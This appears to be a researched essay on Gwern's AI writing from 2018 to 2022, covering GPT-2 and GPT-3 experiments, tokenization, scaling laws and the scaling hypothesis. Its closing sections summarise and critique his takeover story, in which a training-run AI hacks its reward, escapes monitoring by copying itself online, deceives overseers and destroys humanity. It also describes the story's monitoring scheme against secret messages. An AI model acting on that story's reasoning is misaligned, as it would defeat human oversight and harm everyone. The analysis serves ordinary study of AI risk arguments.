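# Gwern and the scaling hypothesis: AI writing on Gwern.net, 2018 to 2022

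## Experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2018 to 2020

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent writer and researcher who publishes long essays on his website, Gwern.net. He revises them for years, so a page begun in 2019 or 2020 can include remarks from 2024. Between 2018 and 2022 he tested OpenAI's text-generating systems, argued that neural networks might reach general intelligence mainly by growing larger (the scaling hypothesis), and wrote a short story about an AI takeover. The tests came first, and he relied on what he saw in them when he later made the argument.

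### Language models

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. It generates new text by choosing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It calculates the probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds real text through the network and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable.

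Training tries to reduce the loss, the average error of these predictions. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

If a model always gave the actual next token a probability of 1/4, its loss would be ln 4, which is about 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. Its perplexity, e raised to the loss in nats, would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

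Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of raw text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, specialised set. In 2019 pretraining a leading model required a company's budget, but an individual could fine-tune a small one on a couple of consumer graphics cards, as Gwern did.

### The 2018 essay on brain data

A year earlier, in his essay *WBE and DRL*, Gwern had looked at another source of progress, using recordings of people's brains and eye movements as extra training data. He credited a Reddit commentator called starspawn0 with the idea. The title refers to whole brain emulation, which would scan a particular brain and run it as software, and deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn a reward. Gwern saw a middle way between the two options that discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) tended to assume, a network that learns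 everything from scratch or a laborious copy of a biological brain. A network learning to drive, for instance, could imitate where human drivers look instead of having to discover for itself which parts of a scene matter.

Gwern sketched a procedure for images in which researchers would show the same pictures to many people while recording their brain activity, train a starting network to match one person's recordings, adjust the starting network a little, and repeat with the next person. The network should retain the general method that human brains share, and with luck it would then need fewer examples to learn new things. He thought this kind of imitation could plausibly reach AGI long before anyone emulated a whole brain.

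Even so, he suspected that a more straightforward approach with far more data would usually do better on any given task. The essay's summary also calls the brain-data approach highly marginal compared with scaling up models and datasets, but that wording may have been written after 2018, since the page cites work from 2019.

### Verse and music with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI withheld it until November and at first released only a version with 117 million parameters. Given a line of verse, the small model soon switched to prose, presumably because poetry had made up a tiny fraction of its training text. To fix this, Gwern fine-tuned it on about three million lines of verse that Allison Parrish had extracted from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. He documented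 the work in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*. The 117-megabyte file of verse lacked titles and authors' names, and it included some prose prefaces.

The work took a few days on consumer graphics cards. After about an hour, the average training loss was 3.62 nats, a perplexity of about 37, and the output had line breaks and archaic pronouns but made little sense. The loss stalled around 2.5 until Gwern lowered the learning rate, then eventually reached about 1.95, a perplexity of 7. These figures measure how well the model fits its corpus, which is only loosely related to the quality of its verse. Gwern warned that easily predicted formatting can make a loss look better than it is.

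Gwern trained one variant on the corpus as a continuous stream and the other on lines that each began with a code for their source book, so that a user could request a style by supplying the code. To find the right code for Alexander Pope, he gave the model some of Pope's verse without a code, looked at which code it generated, and used that in the real prompt.

Scott Alexander, of the blog Slate Star Codex, had earlier failed to get rhyme or metre out of the standard GPT-2, and had concluded that a program that had never heard sound could not learn them from strings of letters. In March 2019 he took this back in *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry*: "I was wrong; it just didn't have enough training data." His best evidence was a passage of mock-Homeric battle verse in what he judged perfect iambic pentameter. Rhyme was less reliable, and when prompted with Pope, the model would produce one excellent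 couplet (he admired "A seraph trembles at the specious glove") and then lose the rhyme, the metre and finally the grammar. Alexander put this down to a failure to maintain the "will to rhyme". A commenter suggested that errors compound because each slightly wrong line becomes part of the text the model is continuing. Gwern later explained such breakdowns in much the same way, saying that in training the models only continue human writing and so get no practice at recovering from their own mistakes.

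Alexander also slipped some lines of Tennyson in among the samples, and admitted that he would have criticized them if he had thought a machine wrote them. Knowing a poem's source can bias a reader for or against it.

Gwern fine-tuned a larger, 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019. Later that year, he and Shawn Presser added contemporary poems to the corpus and trained the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. This model did not fit on their graphics cards, so they borrowed specialised Google chips.

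Imitation limited the quality of the samples, though, because a model that predicts what people write reproduces the bad along with the good. From November 2019 to January 2020, Gwern tried to overcome this limit with a method from OpenAI now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares pairs of samples, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict the person's choices, and the generator then trains against the reward model's scores. He started with poetry but soon gave up, because every poem had different flaws and fixing them took knowledge of the world. Folk tunes in a text notation looked easier.

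*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes Gwern's attempt to improve GPT-2's music by training it on his own preferences. He spent more than 40 hours rating some 7,400 pairs of tunes, over 23 rounds of training. In a final blind test he preferred the tuned model's music in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44 per cent (he reported 46). Coin tosses would give a result at least that lopsided about one time in ten, so the test shows no improvement and no clear harm. The generator kept producing degenerate pieces, often a single note repeated to the end, that the reward model scored highly. Gwern mainly blamed too few ratings, since OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 for some language tasks. He also regretted comparing unrelated tunes, because two versions that share an opening differ in fewer ways, so each judgement gives more information. The failure is weak evidence against the method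 itself. *MusicRL*, a system from 2024, used human feedback to fine-tune a music generator for sound quality and fidelity to a written request.

### GPT-3 and prompt programming

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and a broadly similar design. Earlier models typically needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task, without any change to its parameters, from an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a user supplies for the model to continue. Gwern called this ability meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and took it as a sign of what he termed the blessings of scale.

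Gwern got access to OpenAI's test interface for GPT-3 in June 2020. It did not allow fine-tuning, so the results depended on the prompt. He generated poems in the manner of named poets, parodies of Harry Potter in other novelists' styles, folk tales, explanations of puns, and a rerun of the imaginary conversation in Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence. He measured progress by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. For poems, this was a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and about five, sometimes three, with GPT-3 and a good prompt. These are one enthusiast's estimates, which he did not present as strictly scientific, but a difference that large is hard to explain by his mood.

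GPT-3 also failed at some specific tasks in Gwern's experiments. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, it combined lines from Gray, Spenser, Marvell, Shakespeare and Keats. Whenever Gwern wanted a variation on "Jabberwocky", it recited the original. When it had to decide whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s, it gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities, however many examples he added.

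Turing's examiner also asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. GPT-3 first gave the wrong answer, 71492. Gwern then wrote the numbers as 34,957 and 70,764, lowered the temperature (the setting that governs how often the program picks less likely tokens), and had the interface generate 20 answers and keep the most probable. The result was $105,721, which is correct except for the dollar sign. Because he changed three things at once, this trial alone cannot show that the commas caused the improvement, but other evidence suggests that they accounted for much of it. The interface displayed the model's probabilities, which were low for every answer without commas and much higher with them. Another user, Matt Brockman, tested thousands of sums and found that commas improved accuracy several-fold.

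Gwern called this craft prompt programming. He generally advised writing the beginning of a document that would naturally continue into the desired text. When he simply asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 tended to drift into one-line book reviews, but when he wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody himself, it finished the parody and went on to produce dozens more.

### Byte-pair encoding

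Gwern explained the effect of commas on arithmetic by how GPT-2 and GPT-3 divide text into tokens. Their vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and is built before training by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats the process 50,000 times. One further token marks the end of a document. A common word ends up as a single token and a rare one as several. A text can have a third as many tokens as characters, which mattered because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

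The drawback is that the network receives each token as an arbitrary number. The word "nine" is number 30,888, which doesn't indicate that the word has four letters or how it sounds. To rhyme, the model has to learn from repeated examples which numbers tend to go together, pair by pair. Spelling, anagrams and puns are difficult for the same reason. Arithmetic is difficult because numbers are split inconsistently. "10" may be one token or two, and 70710 may be a single token or any of several sequences, so digits that belong in the same column do not line up. Adding commas limits each group to three digits. Putting spaces between letters gives each letter its own token, and GPT-3's anagrams improved when Gwern did this.

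The evidence on rhyme is less complete. Gwern tried phonetic spelling and several other formats, but none greatly improved the rhymes. This fits his claim that training on tokens had removed the information needed to rhyme and that no prompt could restore it, but the results would look the same if the model were unable to rhyme for some other reason. Training a similar model on characters would settle the question, but he could not do this with GPT-3.

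Alexander was right to withdraw his claim about metre, since the fine-tuned model produced it at length. But "not enough training data" was at best a partial explanation for the failure to rhyme. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on more than 2,000 limericks in 2021 and still could not get rhymes without a rhyming dictionary. GPT-3, trained on vastly more text, improved less at rhyme than at almost anything else. Tokens hide stress and syllables as thoroughly as they hide rhyme, yet the fine-tuned model still learned metre. Perhaps metre can be approximate, while a rhyme needs an exact match between two words some distance apart.

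### Presence and absence of knowledge

Gwern concluded from cases like the sum that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." One good answer shows that the model has the ability, but a bad answer may result from a clumsy prompt, unlucky sampling, the token encoding or too short a context window. He wanted critics to rule out these causes before declaring that language models could never do something.

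The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-3 handled them all well. In August, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about either. OpenAI had refused them access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their 157 tests, as they explained in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Davis and Marcus (2022), *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Gwern objected that the two had first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a game running an altered GPT-3, and kept the ones that version got wrong. By his account, the unaltered model then solved half of a set chosen for its difficulty.

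Selecting outputs can also overstate a model's ability. If a model picks at random between two possible answers, someone who tries five prompts has about a 97 per cent chance (1 − (1/2)⁵) of seeing at least one right answer. The positive half of the maxim therefore holds only when the success is unlikely to come from chance or memorised text. A long original parody easily meets this condition, unlike a yes-or-no answer. Even a real ability may be of little use if it appears one time in five. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* reports GPT-3 answering that a blade of grass has one eye. Gwern responded to such failures by pointing out that the prompt can tell the model to reject nonsense questions, but this helps only users who think of it.

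The negative half of the maxim has a worse problem, because if only the existence of a successful prompt counts, no number of failures can show that the model lacks an ability. There is always another prompt to try. Gwern's practice was better than his maxim. For rhyme, he proposed a mechanism that would make every prompt fail. For the odd-or-even task, he looked at the probabilities directly and found no trace of learning. The second finding proved fragile, because GPT-3 almost got the task right when another user had it work through the digits pair by pair. Writing out intermediate steps allows more calculation than the fixed amount available in one pass through the network.

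Later models no longer made many of the mistakes the critics had listed. In June 2022 Alexander repeated Marcus's questions word for word on a newer OpenAI model. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* records mostly correct answers, though the model still lost track of a set of keys left in a pub. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten (2022), Marcus accepted that any given example was now more likely to get a correct answer. Davis kept finding errors that summer, and said in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) that he had somewhat cherry-picked the examples for failure.

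Later models improved at different speeds on the weaknesses Gwern had listed. Memory was the simplest to improve, and by 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens. Rhyme improved more slowly. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, still could not write rhyming verse, and in later notes Gwern attributed the gains to larger models memorising more pairs of rhyming words. GPT-4 explained a pun on "brick and mortar" that GPT-3 could not explain, but it still failed at some tasks involving individual letters. Gwern wrote in June 2024 that aphorisms had no viable solution, because nobody knew how to make a language model ponder at length and return a short list of its best ideas. Three months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

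## The argument of "The Scaling Hypothesis", May 2020

Before GPT-3, Gwern had expected that language models would stop being worth enlarging at around 100 billion parameters, because the gains already seemed to be tailing off in several models larger than GPT-2. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss still roughly matched the trend from far smaller models. When he first took an interest in AI, in 2004, he thought the idea that intelligence would come from sheer computing power was numerology. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote of the idea's advocates that "I was wrong and they were right."

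*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 appeared. It began as a section of Gwern's newsletter, *May 2020 News*, and he later moved it to its own page. Parts of the present text are newer, including a count of GPT-3's rivals as of 26 October 2020, a footnote that refers to December 2020, and an appendix on agency that discusses a robot system from 2022. Gwern also answered one of his own questions in a bracketed note from October 2025.

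### Scaling laws

The trend came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of network used in the GPT models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrank the loss by the same proportion. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. For a model of the best size with enough data, the loss in nats per token was

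L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Similar laws held for the number of parameters and the amount of data, as long as nothing else was in short supply. The ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss.

GPT-3 extended the curve well beyond that range. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The formula from January predicts a loss of 1.76 for that much compute. The curve fitted to the GPT-3 models, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, gives 1.73. The close match is partly luck, because the test texts differed, but the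 curve showed no sign of bending.

It was less clear how to divide the compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model five times larger and only twice as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and used the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, with over four times the data, and it beat Gopher and GPT-3. Their findings led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier rule was biased because it relied on the early stages of training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned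 the precision of some of the 2022 estimates.

For a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the 2020 rule, starting from GPT-3, implies about 27 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The 2022 rule implies about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Gwern, who had written in 2020 of heading to trillions of parameters, predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022) that growth in parameter counts would halt. The 2022 rule did not weaken the case for scaling itself, since it meant that compute could improve performance more than GPT-3's curve suggested. But it made text a more likely bottleneck. Lukas Finnveden had estimated in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, contained a little over one trillion tokens, although he thought other sources could supply at least ten times that.

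### Blessings of scale

A falling loss does not explain why GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern saw this as one case of the blessings of scale, the observation that stability, generalisation and meta-learning improve as models, data and compute grow together. One of his examples came from CoinRun and Procgen, games whose levels a program generates. Agents that trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, but with thousands of levels they began to succeed on ones they had never seen. In another example, OpenAI trained a network to control a robot hand in millions of simulations with randomly varied conditions, and it learned to probe its surroundings and adapt during each run. These are selected successes, so they show that the pattern occurs but give little evidence of how often it fails.

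Gwern suggested that a network with far more parameters than it needs behaves like a vast collection of small sub-models that average out, rather than memorising its training data. Sub-models that fit different accidental patterns in the data cancel one another, which leaves a preference for simple solutions.

He used addition as an illustration. A network can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space a general procedure for adding would need, so memorising a small dataset takes less space than learning the procedure. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers alone. With enough varied text, the memorised answers take up more space than the procedure, and training should eventually favour the procedure. Likewise, if the text contains countless slightly different small tasks, a general method for learning tasks takes less space than a separate solution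 for each.

Gwern pieced this guess together from several lines of research and had no experiment that tested it directly. Arithmetic scores in the GPT-3 family fit it, since they barely changed among the smaller models and then rose steeply. But his own account of tokens could also explain the scores, because a model can hardly learn to add until it has learned how the digits are split into tokens.

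These observations led him to the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once a scalable architecture exists, training ever larger networks on more varied data is enough to produce increasingly general intelligence. He contrasted it with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind. The weak hypothesis also requires enormous computers, but it holds that general intelligence needs several algorithms still to be invented, each of which would then improve with scale.

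### The pretraining thesis

The strong hypothesis also needs a reason why predicting text should require intelligence. Gwern described what a model learns as its loss falls, using illustrative figures in bits per character. A program that guesses bytes at random needs 8 bits per byte. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to just under 3. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2, a few sentences in a row can pass for human writing. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits.

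The later gains are tiny in bits. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that cannot connect the name with the pronoun gives "he" and "she" equal chances, which adds one bit to its loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of whether someone who died ten sentences ago is still dead reduces the loss far less, because the question rarely comes up. To close the remaining gap with people, a model would have to get all such cases right, which Gwern argued it could not do without reasoning about causes, physical objects and other people's intentions.

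He called the thesis "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him. It establishes what perfect prediction would require, but a real network might never come close to predicting perfectly. AIXI, an agent that solves AI in theory but would need an impossible computer, has the same drawback. The traces of reasoning in text might be so faint that learning from them would take more text than exists. A network might also keep absorbing facts indefinitely, since that also lowers the loss, or its architecture might be unable to represent abstractions.

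GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, and he then wrote that "apparently, it would've worked fine." His argument relies heavily on the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he made a mistake in the numbers.

### The loss calculations

Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss. He asked what a further 30 per cent reduction would bring if halving the loss had brought so much new ability. According to the fitted curve, a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss by about that much, to 1.24 (2.57 × (3,640 × 1,000)^−0.048).

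The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. The 1.73 is in nats, as its agreement with the earlier scaling law confirms. Measured in the same units, the loss fell by a quarter.

| | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| GPT-3, from the fitted curve | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |
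| Gwern's guess for people | 0.86 | 1.24 | 2.4 |

Even the corrected comparison uses different test data for the two models. Finnveden gives a loss of 2.2 for the GPT-3 model closest in size to GPT-2. The full GPT-3, tested on the same data as that smaller model, has a loss of 1.73, which is 21 per cent lower.

The correction helps Gwern's argument. On his figures, the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring a much smaller improvement than the last step had. If the curve continued, the corrected figures would give a fall of 28 per cent, slightly more than in the last step, which had impressed him so much.

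### Extrapolating to human-level prediction

In a footnote, Gwern asked how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person, and admitted that he was extrapolating "irresponsibly". He had few human scores to work from. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0, or 1.92 with examples in the prompt. OpenAI had put human perplexity between 1 and 2 without citing a source. On another benchmark, GPT-2 had scored 43, compared with an extrapolated human score of 12. He guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which would put the human loss at 0.86.

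Solving the formula for that loss gives 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, that much would be available in 2027, though Gwern noted that most people expected this trend to break down soon. He also estimated that such a model would cost on the order of $10 trillion at 2020 prices, and about $1 billion in 2038 if the price of a given level of performance halved every 16 months.

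These dates are very sensitive to the assumed human loss because the exponent is so small. Lowering that loss by a tenth multiplies the required compute by nine. Gwern also took his factor of two from perplexities but applied it to the loss. If people have half GPT-3's perplexity, their loss is only ln 2 lower, at 1.04 nats, and the formula requires about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute. The same two trends would then give dates of about 2024 and 2030.

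Finnveden also objected that Gwern had measured the gap on LAMBADA but assumed it would close only as fast as the loss on ordinary text, when LAMBADA scores had been improving much faster. Finnveden added that the human score had no source and that Gwern had ignored an expected change in the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas eventually contradict one another, because the loss predicted from compute drops below what the slowly growing supply of data would allow. They estimated that this happens at a loss of about 1.7 nats and about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 was already close to that point, and Gwern's extrapolation goes almost a millionfold past it in compute. The 2022 rule, under which data grows much faster, removes the cause of this contradiction. But language still has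 some unpredictability that no model can eliminate, so the loss must level off somewhere.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden plotted GPT-3's accuracy on 11 kinds of task against its loss. He thought a further 100,000-fold to millionfold increase in compute would more likely than not bring near-perfect scores, but his best guess was that such a model would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. On the tests most like next-word prediction, he thought human-level scores might take about 10²⁷ operations, some 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, if recent progress continued. If progress slowed to the general rate, he expected human-level scores on LAMBADA to take about 10³⁰ operations, which is close to Gwern's answer.

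Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern puts human performance at 0.7 bits per character. At the average of 4.3 characters per token in the web text used in the January 2020 experiments, that is about 2.1 nats per token, which is worse than GPT-3's 1.73. By this standard GPT-3 already predicted text better than people did, yet it plainly did not understand everything it predicted. The conversion is rough because the texts differ, but a model could still match a person's average by remembering more names and stock phrases while reasoning less well. Gwern's thesis avoids this problem because it requires the model to predict every string of text as well as a person would, but no single loss figure can show that it does.

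### Loss and reasoning

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of this argument, agreeing that the loss would keep falling with more compute and data, that it might fall to the true unpredictability of text, and that a model that got there would have a large share of human abilities. Nostalgebraist disagreed about how fast this would happen. If the abilities that matter depend on the last small reduction in loss, reaching them could require far more scale than is feasible.

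As evidence on speed, Gwern cited how much smarter GPT-3 seemed than GPT-2. nostalgebraist replied that prompting cannot measure this, because a larger model may do better just by inferring the prompt's intended task more accurately. Another blogger, janus, had found signs of this in translation from French, where the examples in a prompt seemed mainly to indicate that the task was translation. OpenAI's paper also showed that a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most tasks. So either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or most of its extra size had achieved little.

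nostalgebraist had also read tens of thousands of samples, many from a Tumblr bot that ran on successively larger models. The larger ones went longer before they stopped making sense, but their failures were just as absurd. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore is killed and later turns up in the hospital wing. nostalgebraist expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and to remain weak at abstract reasoning.

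In a comment on the post, janus pointed out that small gains in accuracy on each step can produce a sudden gain on a task with many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. nostalgebraist had not considered this argument, and answered that it matters only while accuracy on single steps is passing through that range. nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the post by the time it appeared, and had added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities emerging abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

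The prediction about reasoning was wrong. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 can sustain long, original arguments in mathematics and programming. But their developers also train them by reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before they answer, so comparing them with GPT-3 does not show whether a lower pretraining loss would have been enough on its own.

The additions also resemble something nostalgebraist thought was missing. In the comments, nostalgebraist described human reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces text much as GPT does, and a "critic", which can reject a whole attempt and ask for another. The blogger did not expect a transformer trained on text prediction to develop this arrangement internally for a long time. A model that tries an approach, detects an error and starts again is doing something similar, although one network does both jobs.

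The strong scaling hypothesis is easier to reconcile with these models than the pretraining thesis, because Gwern never limited it to predicting text. In 2020 he asked whether people would soon be discussing a model 100 times larger, trained on text, video and robotics, as the core of an agent that learns and plans by reinforcement learning. In a note from October 2025, he answered, "Roughly, yes." A supporter of the weak hypothesis could reply that training models to reason was one of the missing algorithms. However, Gwern had already named a simple reinforcement-learning method, PPO, as part of OpenAI's bet on scale. The disagreement is partly about whether making an existing method work on reasoning counts as inventing a new one.

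## The takeover story of March 2022

In 2020 Gwern argued that scaling alone could lead to general intelligence. In March 2022 he published a short story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, in which this happens overnight and nobody notices. The story began as a reply in a discussion thread, according to its LessWrong page. In the preface he invites readers to imagine a hard takeoff, a rise from limited to overwhelming AI capability within days or weeks, using "solely known sorts of NN [neural network] & scaling effects". He has revised the text since, as shown by a joke about Twitter's new name that must date from 2023 or later.

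Gwern linked much of the story's jargon to research papers and reports of real security failures. The links were visible at first, but he later hid them until the reader reached the end of the page. He explained on LessWrong that he wanted people to dismiss the jargon as made up the first time they read the story, then go back and find that the papers were real. One commenter guessed that ten people would skim the story for every one who read it twice.

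### From a training run to a takeover

The story opens at MoogleBook, an invented technology company, where a researcher reruns an experiment called HQU because a reviewer wants error bars. HQU evolves programs out of basic mathematical operations and keeps those that earn the most reward on a huge range of games, text-prediction exercises and web tasks. This produces a neural network that continues to learn as it works. An international agreement requires a month's notice for runs above 50,000 petaflop/s-days, about 14 times GPT-3's compute, and this run stays below that limit. The limit followed an accident with a system that needed more than 75,000 petaflop/s-days. The plot assumes that compute is a poor measure of danger, since better methods and leftovers from earlier projects can let a smaller run reach the same ability.

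At three in the morning, HQU suddenly starts solving a whole class of problems in a new way and acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. Gwern calls this grokking, which is when a network that already fits its training data abruptly begins to generalise. The change appears as only a small bump on graphs that average over every task. GPT-3's arithmetic is some evidence that an ability can jump while the average loss falls smoothly. But a concept of oneself is a far bigger thing to acquire in one night, and the story's own experts expected it only in models at least a hundred times larger than any in existence. Gwern attributes it to unusually large training batches and some luck.

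HQU then has to predict a piece of web text about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it can safely turn on its makers and cover the world in paperclips. (The name and the story's title come from the paperclip-shaped assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office.) Clippy's history resembles HQU's, so HQU assigns a probability of 0.001 per cent to being Clippy. Its choices shift slightly towards what Clippy would do, and it counts those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy. Soon the probability is 0.1 per cent and rising by one unit of log odds an hour. At that rate it would reach 50 per cent in about seven hours, if the logarithms are natural. This assumes that the model uses the same beliefs to predict characters in a text and to choose its own actions, and that it keeps them from one task to the next.

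Even a tiny probability matters because the possible reward is so large. While playing Clippy's part, HQU imagines seizing the computers that calculate its reward, setting the reward to an enormous value, and taking over the world so that nobody can change it back. It knows that people did not intend this, but the expected reward outweighs everything else. The story assumes that training with rewards produces a system that wants reward and will get it by any route it can imagine. One LessWrong commenter objected that such training only reinforces actions that have already earned reward, so it need not create a desire for a reward the system has never had. Another, jbash, pointed out that common number formats can represent infinity. If HQU could give itself an infinite reward, it would have nothing more to gain from conquest.

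MoogleBook has given HQU live internet access because it wants agents that can use real websites. HQU finds a badly secured site and copies itself there without setting off an alarm. This could happen only at a company that lets a system in training reach the internet and does not monitor what it sends out. The system, which Gwern now calls Clippy, cannot tell whether anyone has noticed the escape and decides that lying low is riskier than moving fast.

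Clippy steals cryptocurrency, rents cloud computers with the money, and within days controls about a billion devices, half of which it can spare for research. Half a billion devices running for seven days would provide about 107,000 times the computing used to train HQU, which was equivalent to about 33,000 devices running for one day. This is close to the factor of 100,000 that Gwern gives, but the calculation treats a device on a home internet connection as equal to one in a data centre. A commenter who had written supercomputer software doubted that a copy spread across the cloud could come within five orders of magnitude of the original's performance, and a loss that large would cancel the gain. Gwern had allowed for part of this problem. Clippy first uses the scattered machines for search, which needs little communication between them, and when it does train across them, each exchange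 of updates takes several hours.

Meanwhile a government laboratory has a far larger system, LevAIthan. Its builders have split it into many parts, each less capable than a person. The parts communicate in readable text, and the builders randomly replace some of them with humans to block secret messages. These checks also make the system slow. By the time it advises its overseers to "push the big red button now", Clippy has had most of a day to act. The managers lack the authority to do so, so they order a second run and start auditing the first, and drones under Clippy's control destroy the machine. The plot assumes that safety measures slow a system down and that nobody has prepared a quicker response for emergencies.

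Clippy trains a successor that matches or exceeds people at almost everything. It kills humanity with tiny self-replicating machines, and the remaining nuclear missiles launch. The last headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have no text under them. Several readers thought this was the weakest part. One asked how Clippy could build new machines without factories, and PoignardAzur argued that even after killing everyone, it would need years to rebuild mining, power generation and repairs, and could fail at any point. Gwern replied that critics kept overlooking the war and the engineered plagues, and that computers alone need much less electricity than a civilisation. He gave a fuller account of how people might die than of how the computers would keep running.

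### The value of a hundredfold increase in compute

Gwern estimates the benefit of Clippy's extra compute with a figure from game-playing programs. Ten times more compute for search, he writes, might be worth 200 Elo points, the units of the chess rating system. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For 200 points, the figure is 76 per cent, close to the story's 75. A hundredfold increase gives 400 points and 91 per cent, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives 99 per cent.

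These percentages assume that the two sides start out equal. Each 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so an attacker who starts with a 1 per cent chance of winning reaches only about 9 per cent with a hundred times the compute. A plan that requires winning ten contests in a row, each with a 91 per cent chance, succeeds 39 per cent of the time if the results are independent.

A board game also has fixed rules, so a program can calculate the exact consequences of any move. Clippy has to search through its own predictions of what people and machines will do, and searching longer does not correct a wrong prediction. The figure is more plausible for the story's two examples, proving theorems and finding faults in software, because a computer can check the results, but it is very weak evidence about the odds of controlling a panicking government.

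### Tool AI and agent AI

Some researchers had hoped to avoid such dangers by building only tool AI, which answers questions or makes predictions, and not agent AI, which plans and acts towards goals. Gwern had long argued that tools tend to become agents, because people find a system more useful when it can act. In the story, this is why MoogleBook trains HQU on tasks that require action.

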